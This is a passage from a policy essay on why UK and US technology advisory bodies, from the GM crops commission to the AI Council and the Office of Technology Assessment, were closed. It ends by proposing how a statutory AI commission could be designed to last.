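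The other body, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, dealt with genetically modified crops. Launching it in June 2000, the Cabinet Office minister Mo Mowlam promised that it would be powerful and would look beyond the science at what mattered most to people, according to Farmers Weekly's *GM adviser voices consumer concern*. In September 2001 the commission published *Crops on Trial*, a review of the government's field trials. Just Food reported that it called for a wider debate on the ethics of genetic modification and for protection for organic growers. The government held a national debate in 2003, and most participants were uneasy about the crops.

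In December 2004 ministers published a review by Neil Williams, who recommended closing the commission by the end of the financial year. They accepted his advice (Hansard, 2004). Farmers Weekly's *GM commission to be abolished* reported that the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, was said to have been hostile to the commission. It also reported the Guardian's claim that the commission was closing because it had repeatedly "placed obstacles" in the way of the government's plans for GM crops. A junior minister, Elliot Morley, denied this, writing that the commission had done an excellent job but had reached the end of its work programme.

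Morley's explanation is odd, because the members of a permanent body can write another programme. Unwelcome advice seems more likely to have contributed to this closure than to any other discussed here. This is still unproven, since Williams was independent and, by Morley's account, wanted a similar body with a wider remit to take over.

### The AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

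In 2016, MPs proposed a Commission on Artificial Intelligence that would, among other things, advise ministers on any regulation needed to put "limits to [AI's] progression". Neither of the two bodies that ministers later created had a clear instruction to do this.

The AI Council, made up mainly of business leaders and academics, advised ministers on making Britain stronger in AI. Tabitha Goldstaub, a technology entrepreneur, chaired it, and the government announced the other members in 2019. The council's main publication, the *AI Roadmap* of January 2021, made 16 recommendations on research, skills, data and public trust. The most prominent was for a national AI strategy, which the government published that September. Ministers were already keen on AI, so they were easy to persuade.

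The government closed the council in the summer of 2023, when its members' terms ran out, and said it would consult a wider group of experts instead. The government had not promised to establish the council by statute, so it did not need Parliament's permission to close it.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was closer to what the MPs wanted. Ministers announced it in November 2017 to advise on the ethical use of data and AI and to find gaps in regulation. Roger Taylor, its first chair, led a board of outsiders, but the staff worked inside a government department. In 2018 ministers said they would give the centre a statutory footing, which would have protected its independence, but they never did.

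The centre published useful work. In 2020 its board reported on how websites target people with content and on bias in software that makes decisions. The report on bias recommended requiring public bodies to explain publicly how they use algorithms in important decisions about people. Officials produced a standard form for this in 2021, and in February 2024 the government said its departments would have to use it. By then the government had disbanded the board. That same month it renamed the remaining staff the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a name for a team that helps organisations use AI.

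The centre therefore did part of the job proposed in 2016. It looked for gaps in regulation and surveyed the public, but did not advise on how far AI should be allowed to go. Ministers and their officials wrote the principles themselves. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a March 2023 government white paper that set out five principles for existing regulators to interpret, without any new legal duty.

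The timing of the closures was poor. In August 2023, just as ministers were closing both groups of outside advisers, that committee published a list of 12 challenges for anyone governing AI, the last of which was a possible threat to human life. AISI, which followed in November, could examine models far better than either group, but it did not answer Baroness Harding's question of what those models should be allowed to do.

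### The Office of Technology Assessment

The United States Congress had a much larger permanent body, the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created it in 1972 because members felt they depended too heavily on the president's officials for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the two houses.

A study usually began with a request from a congressional committee. If the board approved it, the staff formed an advisory panel of experts and representatives of groups with an interest in the subject, such as companies and unions. The panel criticised the work but did not have to agree with the result. Outside reviewers then checked the draft. The final report normally set out several policies, with the case for and against each, and left Congress to choose.

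The staff published about 750 reports in this way. The reports' neutrality helped the office survive changes of party control for two decades, but it also made them less appealing to legislators who wanted support for a decision they had already made. Many reports took a year or two, which was too long for some debates.

In November 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress after promising to cut the cost of government. They could hardly cut other agencies without cutting Congress's own spending, and the office, which cost about $22 million a year, was a convenient target. Critics said that it was slow and that Congress could get similar advice from the National Academies or its other support agencies. Some conservatives also remembered its sceptical reports on President Reagan's plan for missile defence. But Amo Houghton, a Republican and former head of a glass company, defended the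 office, and the House voted at one stage to keep a smaller version of it. The final spending law gave the office only enough money to close, and it closed in September 1995.

The closure saved about 1% of what Congress spent on itself. Congress did not repeal the 1972 act, so a future Congress could reopen the office by funding it. Supporters have tried several times to get that funding. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million, but the money was not in the final law. Congress has instead expanded the technology work of its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which set up a dedicated team, also in 2019. A study by the National Academy of Public Administration favoured this approach. The team has a secure place in an existing agency and access to government records, but no bipartisan board of legislators chooses its subjects.

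### What the closures have in common

| Body | Years | Legal basis | Had control just changed party? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution | 1970–2011 | Royal warrant | Yes | Ministers abolished it |
| Office of Technology Assessment | 1972–1995 | Statute | Yes, in Congress | Congress stopped its funding |
| Human Genetics Commission | 1999–2012 | None of its own | Yes | A departmental committee replaced it |
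| Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission | 2000–2005 | None of its own | No | Ministers accepted a review that recommended closure |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 2018–2023, as a body with an outside board | None, despite a promise | No | Ministers disbanded the board and kept the staff |
| AI Council | 2019–2023 | None | No | Ministers let it lapse |

Cost mattered in at least three of these closures, mostly because a new government or majority wanted to be seen cutting spending. The savings were too small to make much difference. In the other three cases, the party that created the body also closed it, so changes of government only partly explain the closures.

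Officials gave duplication as a reason for closing both of the longest-lived bodies. The bodies' own success may have contributed to this, because a body that draws attention to a neglected subject encourages others to study it. Once universities, charities and departments employ their own specialists, a minister can plausibly ask why the original body is still necessary. An AI commission would face this question from the start, because such institutions already employ AI specialists.

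There are good arguments for closing such bodies. Spelman said she was not willing to delegate responsibility for sustainable development to an external body, and civil servants can treat a subject as somebody else's job if an outside committee deals with it. A permanent body may also run out of important questions. Clover, who thought abolishing the royal commission was a mistake, admitted that some of its recent reports gave the impression of people looking for something to do. Voters also cannot remove a professor on a commission, as they can a minister who gives the Cabinet bad advice.

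These arguments support reviewing a body, giving it new members or narrowing its work more strongly than they support doing without one. An outside adviser cannot make policy, so ministers remain responsible whatever it recommends. Closing the body disperses people who know why earlier advice failed. The money saved is usually very small compared with the cost of one bad decision about a dangerous technology.

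### Designing a body that lasts

There are too few cases to be sure which features helped a body last. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution passed a regular review three years before the coalition announced its closure, and the Office of Technology Assessment closed despite its bipartisan control. A broad subject probably helped both last as long as they did, because their members could turn to other topics when one controversy faded. The biotechnology commission was tied to a single dispute about crops and lasted less than five years.

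A statute helps a body survive mainly by making closure slower and more public. The coalition that abolished the royal commission also wanted to close the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the embryo research regulator. Department of Health (2011) explained that this would need legislation and a consultation on who should take over its work. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Future of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* records that Academy fellows took part in consultations and discussions over the following two years. In July 2013 the government decided to keep the authority, partly because somebody would still have had to license the clinics, so closure would have moved much of the cost elsewhere. Purely advisory bodies lack this protection because they have no licensing work that someone else would have to take over.

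The Law Commission for England and Wales shows that an advisory body can last. Parliament created it by statute in 1965 to recommend legal reforms, and it still operates. Since 2009 ministers have had to report to Parliament each year on what they have done with its proposals. Its subject also helps it survive, since old laws need repair under every government and few of its projects threaten a minister's main policies. Advice to stop a company from training a new AI model would be far more contentious.

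An AI commission could combine several of these protections. Parliament could create it by statute, let it choose most of its own subjects, fund it for five years at a time, and set a deadline for the government's replies. Parliament could also give the members a regular task that ministers would miss if the commission closed, such as publishing a yearly estimate of when AI systems might reach particular capabilities and explaining how the previous year's estimate turned out.

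None of this could stop a future parliament from ending the commission, and a slow period in AI might threaten it as much as an angry minister would. If progress stalled for three years, the commission's yearly estimate would hardly change, and somebody would propose closing it to save money. The founding law could let the commission shrink to a few staff and one meeting a year, and require it to resume full work when AI systems passed an agreed test. This would preserve its records and some of its expertise until the government needed them.
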